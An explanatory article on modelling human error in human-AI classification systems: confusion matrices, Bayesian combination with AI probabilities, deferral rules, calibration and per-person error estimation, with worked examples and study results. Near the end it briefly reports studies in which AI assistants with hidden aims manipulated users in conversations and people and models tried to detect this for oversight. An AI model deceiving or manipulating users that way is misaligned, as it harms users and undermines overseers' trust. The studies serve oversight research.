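# Modelling human error in human-AI systems: global confusion matrices and individual behaviour models

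## What is a model of human error, and what does a human-AI system use it for?

A model of human error is an estimate of how often, and in what way, a person answers a question wrongly. Designers of human-AI systems use these estimates to decide how much weight to give a person's answer relative to a machine's prediction, or which of the two should answer. The models range from the simplest, a single table of error rates applied to every person and every item, to the most detailed, a learned function that predicts how a particular person will respond to a particular item.

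The task is classification, which means deciding which class from a fixed list each case (an image, a scan, a fraud alert) belongs to. The system observes features of the case, such as the pixels of an image or the amount and destination of a payment. A person looks at the case and gives one label, while an AI model gives a probability for every class. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) study this pairing in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They do not ask the person for a confidence score, because people find it hard to judge their own confidence accurately and doing so takes time. A label is an error if it differs from the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct. The ground truth may come from a panel of experts or from information that the case does not contain, such as a later biopsy.

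Models of human error are probabilistic because people are inconsistent even with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among text annotators, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

### Three ways of working together

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most human-AI systems to three workflows: assistance, combination and delegation. Each workflow requires different knowledge about human error.

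In assistance, the person sees the AI's prediction and makes the final decision. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give clinical decision support, credit assessment and driver assistance as examples. The hope is for complementarity, where the person with the AI does better than either would alone. Steyvers and Kumar describe two reasons this may fail. The person and the AI may make too many of the same mistakes, or differ too much in accuracy, for any gain to be possible. Or a gain may be possible, but the person relies on the AI in the wrong cases. They suggest telling these apart by comparing the person's final decisions with a statistical combination of the person's and the AI's independent answers.

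An error model for assistance therefore has to describe how a person errs after seeing the advice, which may differ from how they err alone. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, predict an average person's error rate on each case with and without the AI's information, and treat the reduction in error as the value of showing it. If the system can show the information in only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to show it where the reduction is largest, and never where it would increase error. Such increases do occur, since advice can confuse people or lead them to rely on a bad prediction.

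In combination, the person and the AI answer separately, and a formula merges their answers. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a project that identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. Kerrigan and colleagues show a distorted photograph of a bear that a person labelled "dog". The AI gave "bear" an adjusted probability of 0.78, and the merged prediction was "bear" at 0.74. To calculate the merged probability, the formula needs the rate at which people label a bear "dog", and more generally the rate at which they give each label for each true class.

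In delegation, also known as learning to defer, either the person or the AI answers each case, and a component called the rejector makes the choice. Online content moderation often works like this: a model removes the obvious violations and people judge the ambiguous posts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which choice minimises the number of errors. The system should defer to the person when

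P(the person is right on this case) > the AI's highest class probability for this case.

The AI answers with its most probable class, so its chance of error is one minus that class's probability. The person's chance of error is one minus their chance of being right. Under the rule, whichever has the smaller chance of error answers, and either can answer if the two are equal. The rule assumes that a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it and ignores the demand on the person's time. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for consulting the person, in which case the person's chance of error has to be lower than the AI's by more than the penalty.

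Nalisnick and colleagues argue that a person can beat even an AI that gives the true probabilities for everything it observes, because the person often has information the system lacks, as a doctor does who has treated a patient for years. This also bears on a worry they raise about delegation, which is that if the rejector required a full account of the person's behaviour, it could use that account to make the predictions without the person. But predicting that a doctor will be right is easier than predicting the doctor's answer. A hospital's records might show that a certain specialist is right on 95% of a certain kind of scan without giving anyone a way to reproduce the specialist's answer on the next one.

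### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table C in which the entry C[y,h] is the probability that a person answers h when the true class is y. The estimate of C[y,h] is the share of past cases of true class y that the person labelled h. Suppose a fraud analyst has reviewed 1,000 alerts, of which 100 turned out to be fraud.

| True class | Analyst answers "fraud" | Analyst answers "legitimate" |
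|---|---|---|
| Fraud (100 alerts) | 0.80 (80 alerts) | 0.20 (20 alerts) |
| Legitimate (900 alerts) | 0.10 (90 alerts) | 0.90 (810 alerts) |

Each row adds up to one. The diagonal holds the correct answers and everything off it is an error of a specific kind, here a missed fraud or a false alarm. (Kerrigan and colleagues put the true classes in the columns, so their table is this one turned on its side.)

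The confusion matrix gives the probability of each human answer given the truth, but a system usually needs the probability of each possible truth given the human's answer. The analyst recognises 80% of frauds, but only 80 of the 170 alerts the analyst called fraud were fraud, which is 47%. Calculating the second probability from the matrix requires knowing how common fraud was to begin with. When a system combines the analyst's answer with an AI's prediction, it uses the AI's probabilities for the case instead of that overall rate.

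A person can do badly on one class and still give informative answers. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual condition for two classes, which is that the two error rates should sum to less than one. An analyst who misses 60% of frauds but wrongly flags only 10% of legitimate payments meets this condition, and is four times as likely to answer "fraud" for a real fraud as for a legitimate payment. If the error rates sum to exactly one, the two rows of the confusion matrix are identical and the analyst's answer provides no evidence about the true class.

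A rejector can also use the matrix. If nothing else is known about the analyst, the chance that they judge an alert correctly is 0.80 times the probability of fraud plus 0.90 times the probability that the payment is legitimate. For an alert that the AI rates 70% legitimate, this is 0.87, which is higher than the AI's 0.70, so the alert goes to the analyst. At 95% legitimate, it is 0.895, which is lower than the AI's 0.95, so the AI keeps the case. In general, the AI answers when it puts the probability of "legitimate" above about 0.89 or of "fraud" above about 0.82, and the analyst gets the rest. Because the rejector uses only these two fixed thresholds on the AI's confidence, it treats alerts with the same AI probabilities identically, even if the analyst nearly always gets one type right and another wrong.

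### Calibration and conditional independence

All of these calculations treat the AI's probabilities as correct, so it matters whether those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If they are, about 70% of the alerts to which the AI gives a 70% chance of being legitimate will be legitimate.

Whether an AI's probabilities match the observed frequencies depends on how one groups the cases. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 alerts a 70% chance of being legitimate. Half the alerts are domestic and half foreign, and 450 of the domestic and 250 of the foreign alerts are legitimate. The AI is perfectly calibrated over the whole thousand, but 70% is much too high for the foreign alerts, of which 50% are legitimate, and too low for the domestic ones, of which 90% are. Nalisnick and colleagues define a predictor as calibrated with respect to a grouping if the probability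 it assigns to a class equals the frequency of that class within the case's group. If all cases form a single group, an AI that gave every alert the same 10% chance of fraud would be calibrated as long as one alert in ten was fraud. Only the true probabilities meet the definition when each distinct set of features has its own group. Machine-learning researchers commonly group cases by the AI's highest class probability, which is a fairly coarse grouping. How fine the grouping has to be differs between combination and delegation.

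Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the true class is known, the AI's output gives no further information about what the person will answer. The two answers can still be related, since a competent analyst and a competent AI will agree most of the time because both tend to be right. The analyst in the table misses 20% of real frauds. Under conditional independence, that rate is the same for the frauds the AI flags with near certainty and for those it rates as 50% likely to be fraud. If the analyst instead missed 5% of the first group and 35% of the second, because the same frauds are hard for both, the assumption would be false.

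Kerrigan and colleagues rely on this assumption for their combination formula. They concede that it is unlikely to hold exactly, though the dependence in their two image datasets looked fairly weak. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes a similar assumption for easy cases, where human slips are rare and look like random noise, but warns that it can fail badly when the person and the model share systematic weaknesses, for instance on particular subpopulations or visual artefacts. The delegation rule does not need this assumption because it compares two probabilities for one case, however the errors behind them are related.

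### Two questions inside the word "global"

Calling a confusion matrix "global" may mean that it covers all people or that it covers all cases. A model of human error can describe everyone's errors, a group's or one person's. Separately, it can let the error rate depend on nothing, the true class, the features of the case, or the AI's advice.

| Whose errors? | Depends on nothing | Depends on the true class | Depends on the case's features | Depends on the AI's advice |
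|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | One accuracy figure | **Global confusion matrix** | One shared function of the features | Average error with and without advice |
| A group's | One accuracy figure per group | One matrix per group | One function per group | A group's response to advice |
| One person's | One accuracy figure per person | **Individual confusion matrix** | **Individual behaviour model** | Individual behaviour model with the advice as an input |

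A model in one column usually also uses the information in the columns before it. For example, a model that uses the features will usually distinguish true classes too, and Giacchetta and colleagues' model of advice uses both. They kept the true class because people confuse some classes more than others, and because showing people the AI's information changes their errors differently for each class.

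Much of the vocabulary for the columns comes from research on label noise, meaning wrong labels in the data that train an AI. Diochnos sorts noise models by what the chance of a wrong label may depend on. Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability, class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each true class, and instance-dependent noise lets the rate vary with the case. Researchers usually justify instance-dependent noise by noting that cases near the boundary between two classes look alike and are harder for a human expert. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the two simpler models treat all cases of a class as equally prone to error. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most methods at that time assumed noise that did not depend on the case, because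 the alternative was complex to model.

The confusion matrix of Kerrigan and colleagues is global over both people and cases. For each image, they drew one label at random from those that many online workers had given, so the matrix describes no particular worker, and they applied the same matrix to every image. They also tried a version with a single accuracy figure for the human, which belongs one cell to the left. *PLACO* (2026), a method for teams of several people and an AI, estimates a separate matrix for each person. These individual matrices are still global over cases, so a person who misses 20% of frauds is treated as having a 20% chance of missing each one.

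An error model can also describe a group of people, as a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), a paper on crowd labelling, describes a method that sorts workers into a fixed number of clusters with similar confusion matrices. Another compromise is partial pooling, which gives each person separate error rates but pulls them towards the group's average, most strongly for people with few labels.

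An individual behaviour model uses the features of a case and a person's identity or history to predict what that person will answer or whether they will err. Unlike a global model, its predictions can vary with both the case and the person. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) gives each labeller a separate function of the case, so a shared function is the special case with only one labeller. In the column for advice, *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models the AI's recommendation as changing how a person weighs the information in a case, and therefore their decision.

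The grid leaves out some influences on human error. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models how a person's reliability changes over time, and its delegation rule compares the AI with the person's current chance of being right. Information that only the person has is harder to model, because the system can at best average over it.

Each step down or to the right in the grid also multiplies the number of values to estimate. ImageNet-16H, one of Kerrigan and colleagues' datasets, has 16 classes, so a single matrix has 240 free entries. Nalisnick and colleagues count 28,997 human classifications in the dataset, from 145 participants. Separate, unpooled matrices for all the participants would have 34,800 free entries in total, more than the number of classifications.

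## How is a confusion matrix combined with an AI's prediction, and what does it gain?

A confusion matrix lets a system treat a person's bare label as evidence and combine it with the AI's probabilities. Kerrigan and colleagues derive the formula for this from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

### From Bayes' theorem to a formula

Write m for the AI's output on a case, h for the person's label and y for a possible true class. Bayes' theorem gives

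P(y | h, m) ∝ P(h | y, m) × P(y | m).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one calculates the right-hand side for every class and divides each result by the total.

P(y | m) is the probability of class y given the AI's output m, before considering the person's label. It comes from calibrating the AI's output. P(h | y, m) is the probability that the person would answer h if the true class were y and the AI's output were m. Estimating it directly would mean measuring the person's error rates separately for every possible AI output, which isn't feasible with ordinary amounts of data.

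The derivation gets past this by assuming conditional independence, under which P(h | y, m) equals P(h | y), the entry C[y,h] of the confusion matrix. So

P(y | h, m) = C[y,h] × P(y | m) ÷ (the sum of C[k,h] × P(k | m) over all classes k).

To combine a confusion matrix with an AI's prediction, one multiplies each entry in the matrix column for the person's label by the AI's probability for that entry's class, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

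Suppose two readers examine scans for a disease, and their clinic has pooled their past answers into one confusion matrix. The matrix shows that they answer "disease" for 80% of diseased scans (the sensitivity) and "no disease" for 80% of healthy ones (the specificity). On a new scan, the AI gives a 0.25 probability of disease, and the reader on duty says "disease".

| Possible truth | AI's probability | Chance that a reader says "disease" | Product | Combined probability |
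|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| No disease | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.429 |

The AI alone would have answered "no disease", but the combined answer is "disease", with a probability of 0.571. This probability would be the same for any of the readers, because they share a matrix. If the reader had said "no disease", the probability of disease would have fallen to 0.077.

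The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. The AI's odds of disease are 1 to 3. A reader is four times as likely to say "disease" for a diseased scan as for a healthy one, so that label multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 3, or a probability of 0.571. The combined answer agrees with the reader whenever the AI's probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.8, and with the AI outside that range. The delegation rule would make the same choices here, since these readers are right 80% of the time on both diseased and healthy scans. The gain from combining in this example is the probability itself. A clinic that sees 0.571 knows the case is close to even and can order another test.

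With more than two classes, the combined answer can be one that neither the person nor the AI gave. Suppose the AI gives "cat" a probability of 0.45, "dog" 0.40 and "wolf" 0.15, and the person answers "wolf". If people call 1% of cats, 20% of dogs and half of all wolves "wolf", multiplying these rates by the AI's probabilities gives 0.0045 for cat, 0.080 for dog and 0.075 for wolf. After normalising, "dog" wins with a probability of about 0.50. The person's answer makes "cat" very unlikely but leaves "dog" plausible, because people often mistake dogs for wolves but rarely mistake cats for them. A single accuracy figure for the person could not distinguish between these two errors.

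### Results on two sets of images

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of human labels collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. CIFAR-10H covers 10,000 photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-16H covers photographs in 16 classes, distorted by four levels of visual noise. They fitted the confusion matrix and the calibration on 70% of the images, counted errors on the other 30%, and averaged the results over many random splits.

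| Dataset | AI's error rate | Person's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

In both cases the AI was less accurate than the person, but adding its prediction still removed more than a third of the person's errors.

However, each label in these results came from a randomly chosen worker, so the 4.62% error rate is an average across the crowd. The experiment shows that the formula works for labels drawn this way, but it doesn't show how well the formula would work for a particular careful or careless worker.

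Most of the gain on CIFAR-10H came from the AI's probabilities. When the researchers kept only the AI's top label and gave the AI its own confusion matrix, the error rate was 4.71%, slightly worse than the person's. If two members disagree and each has a fixed weight, the one with more weight always wins, so the pair can do no better than that member alone. The AI's probabilities let the weight change from case to case. On ImageNet-16H the labels-only version did much better, with an error rate of 6.78% at the lowest noise level, probably because mistakes among 16 classes are uneven enough for the two matrices to settle many disagreements.

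### When the person and the AI use the same information

To check conditional independence, Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much information the AI's label gives about the person's label among images of the same true class. This conditional mutual information is zero if the two labels are independent given the truth. It was between 0.03 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H it rose from about 0.12 at the lowest noise level to between 0.31 and 0.36 at the highest. When the true class was not held fixed, the mutual information ranged from about 1.4 to 3.0. The dependence that remained within a class was therefore fairly small, but it grew as the images became harder.

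Nalisnick and colleagues describe a case where the formula fails. Suppose the AI's 0.25 already reflects everything visible in the scan, and the reader has only the scan to go on. A quarter of the scans that look exactly like this one are diseased, whatever the reader answers. The formula still multiplies the odds by four and returns 0.571, because it counts the evidence in the scan twice, once through the AI and once through the reader. They prove that the formula must go wrong in this way when the AI's probabilities are the true ones for the features it shares with the person, provided the AI rules out no class entirely and the person's answers are informative. The assumption therefore becomes less safe as an AI improves.

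Their experiments fit this account. On ImageNet-16H, where people and the AI look at the same picture, they varied how well the AI's probabilities matched its accuracy, and the best-matched version never gave the best combined predictions. On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions, they simulated a person who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, while the AI saw only the image. There the best-matched version did give the best combined predictions. The formula is better justified for a doctor who has talked to the patient than for one who looks at the same image as the AI.

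### A model that allows for shared difficulty

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ImageNet-16H data and a combination model that does not need conditional independence. Steyvers and colleagues distorted 1,200 photographs at four noise levels each, making 4,800 images. Each of the 145 participants classified 200 images and rated their confidence in every answer as low, medium or high. Every image received at least six labels from participants. Five image classifiers, each with four degrees of tuning to the noise, labelled the same images.

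In their model, every class has two hidden scores for each image, one for the person and one for the AI, and the true class tends to score higher than the rest. The two scores for a class can be correlated, so if a blurred bear scores high as a dog for the AI, it may well do so for the person too. The AI's scores appear directly in its probabilities, while the person's appear only through one label, chosen with some randomness, and one confidence rating. The researchers estimated the correlation along with everything else and used the fitted model to infer the true class of images not used in the fitting. They had few observations of each participant, so they used the same settings for everyone, which means this is still a global model of people.

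The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and an AI, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two AIs. A person and an AI therefore provide more independent evidence than two people or two AIs. This is why an AI that is somewhat less accurate than a person can be a better partner for that person than a second person.

Steyvers and colleagues also switched parts of the combination on and off to see what each contributed. The part most like a confusion matrix corrects for errors specific to each class.

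| What the combination uses | Accuracy, lowest noise | Second level | Third level | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific error correction and both confidences | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.748 |
| Both confidences, no error correction | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Error correction and AI's confidence only | 0.928 | 0.902 | 0.844 | 0.738 |
| Error correction and person's confidence only | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.823 | 0.701 |
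| None of these | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.769 | 0.636 |

At the highest noise level, the error correction raised accuracy from 0.722 to 0.748. At the lowest, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across all conditions, the error correction raised the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 11% (0.101 in log odds), the person's confidence also raised it by about 11% (0.104), and the AI's confidence raised it by about 29% (0.257).

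Recording which classes people confuse helped about as much as asking them to rate their confidence as low, medium or high after each answer. This comparison may overstate the confusion matrix's benefit, because the error correction covered the AI's class-specific mistakes as well as the person's. Kerrigan and colleagues had left out human confidence, but these results suggest that even a crude rating is worth collecting if participants have time to give one.

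### Why the two have to be about equally accurate

Suppose the readers are again right 80% of the time, and an AI's confidence in its answer is 90% on half the scans and 60% on the other half. If those confidence levels are accurate, the AI is right 75% of the time overall. The combination follows the AI on the first half and the reader on the second, so it is right 85% of the time, which beats both. If the AI's confidence is instead 99% on half the scans and 85% on the rest, the AI and the combination are both right 92% of the time, because the AI's confidence is never low enough for an 80% reader to change the answer. Combining also gains nothing when the AI is very weak, because its confidence is never high enough to overrule the reader.

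Kerrigan and colleagues' results for individual AI models show the same thing. The table below uses the figures from their appendix, which gives slightly lower combined error rates (2.78% and 6.03%) for the two pairs reported earlier.

| Images | AI model | Person's error | AI's error | Combined error | Reduction from the better member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | PreResNet-164 | 4.62% | 5.00% | 2.43% | 47% |
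| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.78% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet-BC | 4.62% | 3.25% | 2.01% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-110 | 4.62% | 11.28% | 3.83% | 17% |
| ImageNet-16H, lowest noise | VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.10% | 6.03% | 40% |
| ImageNet-16H, second level | VGG-19 | 14.07% | 12.58% | 7.89% | 37% |
| ImageNet-16H, third level | VGG-19 | 22.99% | 15.51% | 11.62% | 25% |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise | VGG-19 | 39.76% | 22.07% | 19.63% | 11% |

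The CIFAR-10H rows are the cleaner comparison because only the AI changes. The reduction is largest for the AI whose accuracy is closest to the person's and smallest for the one whose accuracy is furthest from it. In the ImageNet-16H rows, the dependence between the person and the AI also grows with the noise, so the accuracy gap may not explain the whole decline.

Steyvers and colleagues worked out the limit for a harder test, in which a person and an AI together have to beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. In their theory, the accuracy of a mixed pair rises with a quantity r, where

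r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ × a_H × a_M) ÷ (σ² × (1 − ρ²)).

Here a_H and a_M measure how far the true class stands out in the person's and the AI's scores, σ is the spread of the scores and ρ is the correlation between them. For two equally good people or two equally good AIs, the formula reduces to r² = 2a² ÷ (σ² × (1 + ρ)). The theoretical predictions used correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two AIs. With those values, the mixed pair outperforms both other pairs only if a_M is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times a_H.

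The band was also narrow in the data. AlexNet, for example, was weak enough that a person paired with it did not always beat two people. Lower correlation between the person and the AI would widen the band, but it would still have limits even with no correlation.

All of this assumes that someone has measured the AI's accuracy. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider people who haven't measured it and need a rule for using the AI that is sure to help at every level of AI quality they consider possible. They study numerical forecasts rather than class labels. If the AI and the person tend to err in opposite directions, such a rule exists as long as the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth. If they tend to err in the same direction, the AI must be good enough, and the person's forecast noisy enough, to outweigh the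 overlap in their errors. In forecasting and social-science data, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Prompting a model to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### How often people now correct the AI

The image classifiers in these experiments date from 2012 to 2017, so their error rates are a poor guide to how much a person adds to a current system. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and about 420 people recruited online. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts, reasoning puzzles and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. For each question, the researchers took the majority answer of three people.

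The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the people on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78%. The best method the researchers tried, which chose between the two answers according to how confident the person and the AI were, reached 69.3%.

Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the small gain. First, the AI was 19 points more accurate than the people, so it rarely made sense to go with the people's answer. Second, people also found many of the questions the AI got wrong hard. Third, the AI's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This third problem would also limit the confusion-matrix formula, because a person's label can change the combined answer only when the AI's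 probabilities show some doubt.

The corrections people made were concentrated in certain kinds of cases. In one set of fact-finding questions, the 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong all needed only one lookup. In conversations where an AI assistant had a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering the user towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI reviewing the conversations detected suspicious links. A confusion matrix for this task would put both kinds of deception in the same row, so it would not show this difference.

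The study's participants were not experts, GPT-5-mini was a small model, and the sample was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed it with 3,957 questions on tasks related to overseeing AI, answered by 416 people and by models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families. This time the two sides were closely matched. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and where Gemini was wrong on 13.2%. Choosing perfectly between the people and Sonnet would have given 78.0% accuracy.

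These shares are probably higher than on tasks in general, because the researchers kept only datasets on which an AI model scored below 70% in screening. Still, people were a more independent check on a model than another AI was. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini.

Shi and colleagues could not use this to get better answers, though. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results. Both 2026 studies chose one side's answer to each question instead of merging the two through a confusion matrix. Merging would require a fixed list of classes, which many of their free-text questions lack.

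## Should everyone share one matrix, or should each person have their own?

The shared matrix in the clinic example averages two readers who err in opposite directions. Reader A answers "disease" readily, catching 95% of diseased scans but clearing only 65% of healthy ones. Reader B answers "disease" less often, catching only 65% of diseased scans but clearing 95% of healthy ones. Their average is the 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity that the clinic has been using for both. Suppose the AI again gives a 0.25 probability of disease and the reader on duty answers "disease".

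| Matrix | Chance of "disease" if diseased | Chance of "disease" if healthy | Combined probability of disease | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.571 | Disease |
| Reader A's own | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.475 | No disease |
| Reader B's own | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.813 | Disease |

A raises so many false alarms that A's answer multiplies the odds of disease by only 2.7, too little to overturn the AI's odds of 1 to 3. B's answer multiplies the odds of disease by 13. The shared matrix multiplies them by four for both, which produces the wrong decision for A. For B, it produces the right decision but makes a fairly clear case look close.

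0.571 is still correct for the two readers taken together. If each reads half of the scans to which the AI gives a 0.25 probability of disease, 57.1% of the scans they label "disease" are diseased. A system that doesn't know which reader gave the label can't improve on this estimate.

The choice of matrix also matters only for some AI probabilities. When the reader answers "disease", the shared matrix gives "disease" as the combined answer if the AI's probability is above 0.20. The threshold is 0.27 with A's own matrix and 0.07 with B's. The shared matrix therefore gives a different answer from A's matrix when the AI's probability is between 0.20 and 0.27, and from B's when it is between 0.07 and 0.20. If the AI's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, individual matrices would rarely change a decision.

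A personal accuracy figure for each reader would not solve the problem, because A and B are both right 80% of the time on an equal mix of diseased and healthy scans.

### Estimating each person's matrix without the ground truth

If the clinic knew the correct answers for enough past scans, it could count each reader's errors directly, but often it has only the readers' answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from such answers alone, provided several people have judged the same cases. They had patient records in mind, where the true response is often unavailable.

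Their model assumes that each case has one true class and that class y occurs with frequency π[y]. Each person j has their own confusion matrix C_j, and the row for the true class gives the probability of each answer they might choose. The model also assumes that people's answers are independent of each other given the true class.

The true classes and the matrices are both unknown, but knowing one would make it easy to estimate the other. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the classes from the matrices and the matrices from the classes. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority answer for each case or a set of matrices in which everyone is usually right.

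The expectation step treats the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability of each true class for every case:

T_i[y] = π[y] × (the product of C_j[y,h_ij] over everyone who labelled case i) ÷ (the same quantity summed over all classes).

Here h_ij is the answer person j gave on case i. This is the combination formula, except that it uses the overall frequency of each class instead of the AI's probability and has one factor for each person.

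Suppose the clinic adds a reader D, whose sensitivity and specificity are both currently estimated at 0.80, and disease is present in a quarter of scans. On one scan, A answers "disease", B "no disease" and D "disease". The product for disease is 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.0665, and for no disease it is 0.75 × 0.35 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.0499. The probability of disease is therefore 0.571. A's and B's answers cancel out exactly, so only D's answer raises the probability from 0.25.

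The maximisation step treats those probabilities as correct and recalculates the matrices, counting each case as partly in one class and partly in another:

C_j[y,h] = (the sum of T_i[y] over cases that person j labelled h) ÷ (the sum of T_i[y] over all cases that person j labelled).

The scan above adds 0.571 of a missed disease and 0.429 of a correct "no disease" to B's record. Suppose B has labelled 100 scans and called 22 of them "disease". If the disease probabilities add up to 18 over those 22 scans and to 12 over the other 78, B's new sensitivity is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 and its new specificity is 66 ÷ 70 = 0.94. The new frequency of each class is its average probability over all cases.

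The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", repeats the two steps until its estimates stop changing. No round makes the observed answers less probable under the model.

With two classes, the method needs more than two readers, because two readers' answers provide only three independent proportions from which to estimate five unknowns. The labels fit equally well if the names of the two classes are swapped and every reader is mostly wrong, so the starting guess has to rule that out. If people make the same mistakes on the same hard cases, their agreement counts in the model as evidence that they are right. Steyvers and colleagues' correlation of about 0.7 between two people suggests that this will often happen.

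Small samples cause another problem. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents software for fitting these models, note that the EM algorithm often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If D's estimated rate of missing diseased scans is 0, the combination formula sets the probability of disease to zero whenever D answers "no disease", whatever the AI predicts.

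### One matrix, separate matrices, or separate matrices with shrinkage

Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, compared three ways of assigning matrices to people. They worked with a web search company that trained its ranking system on human ratings of how relevant a page is to a query. Trained judges rated most pages alone, but the company mixed in a small set that every judge rated. It wanted to learn which ratings each judge confused so that it could plan tutoring and improve its guidelines.

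One model gives all judges a single shared matrix. The Dawid-Skene model gives each judge a separate matrix. A third model, a compromise between these two, also gives each judge a separate matrix but pulls it towards a preset matrix in which judges are usually right, which is known as shrinkage. All three models infer the true ratings and the matrices together.

Shrinkage works roughly like adding imaginary ratings to each judge's record. With Liu and Wang's usual setting, every true class starts with four correct ratings and one of each possible mistake. If a judge using a three-level scale has rated two items of a class, both wrongly, a separate matrix puts their accuracy on that class at zero without shrinkage and at 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 with it. The imaginary ratings matter less as real ones accumulate. For a judge who got 120 out of 200 right, the estimate is 0.600 without shrinkage and 0.602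 with it.

The first experiment used three simulated judges and a three-level scale. One judge was right 80% to 90% of the time depending on the class, another 70% to 80%, and the weakest 50% to 60%. Liu and Wang generated between 5 and 3,000 items and averaged the results over 100 runs at each size.

Separate matrices without shrinkage recovered the true labels slightly better than the other methods at 2,000 and 3,000 items. This should happen with enough data, because the simulation followed that model (Dawid-Skene) exactly. With fewer items their accuracy fell quickly, while separate matrices with shrinkage stayed above 90% accuracy throughout. One of the three classes made up only 5% of items, so 100 items would include only about five of that class from which to estimate a whole row of each judge's matrix. The shared matrix did worst overall, and more data didn't fix this. Even at 3,000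 items its estimates of the class frequencies were wrong, because it used one set of error rates for three quite different judges.

The second experiment used 6,008 real ratings by 148 judges on 48 query-page pairs that the company had chosen because they were hard. The scale had five levels, from "bad" to "perfect", and an especially experienced judge supplied the ground truth. Liu and Wang varied how many ratings they kept per pair and repeatedly split the pairs, using two thirds for training and one third for testing.

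They first inferred the true ratings from the test pairs alone. Separate matrices without shrinkage again degraded most as ratings became scarce. Simple majority voting performed almost as well as the model with shrinkage, probably because these judges were well trained and knew that the company was monitoring them. The model with shrinkage was slightly but consistently better than majority voting once each pair had 30 or more ratings.

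They then reused the matrices estimated from the training pairs, as a human-AI system would when a known person judges a new case. Here the model with shrinkage clearly beat the shared matrix, the unshrunken matrices and majority voting. It also did better than it had without the training pairs, so the matrices had captured something lasting about the judges.

With only five ratings per pair, though, the 48 pairs have 240 ratings in total, or fewer than two per judge. The estimate for a typical judge then comes almost entirely from the preset matrix. Shrinkage performs better there mainly because assuming that a trained judge is usually right is safer than estimating 25 error rates from two ratings.

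### Letting the group set the average

Liu and Wang chose the preset matrix themselves. Partial pooling instead uses the data to estimate the group's average matrix and how much people differ. If they differ little, it moves each person's matrix close to the average, so that all the matrices are nearly the same, but if they differ a lot, it barely changes the individual matrices.

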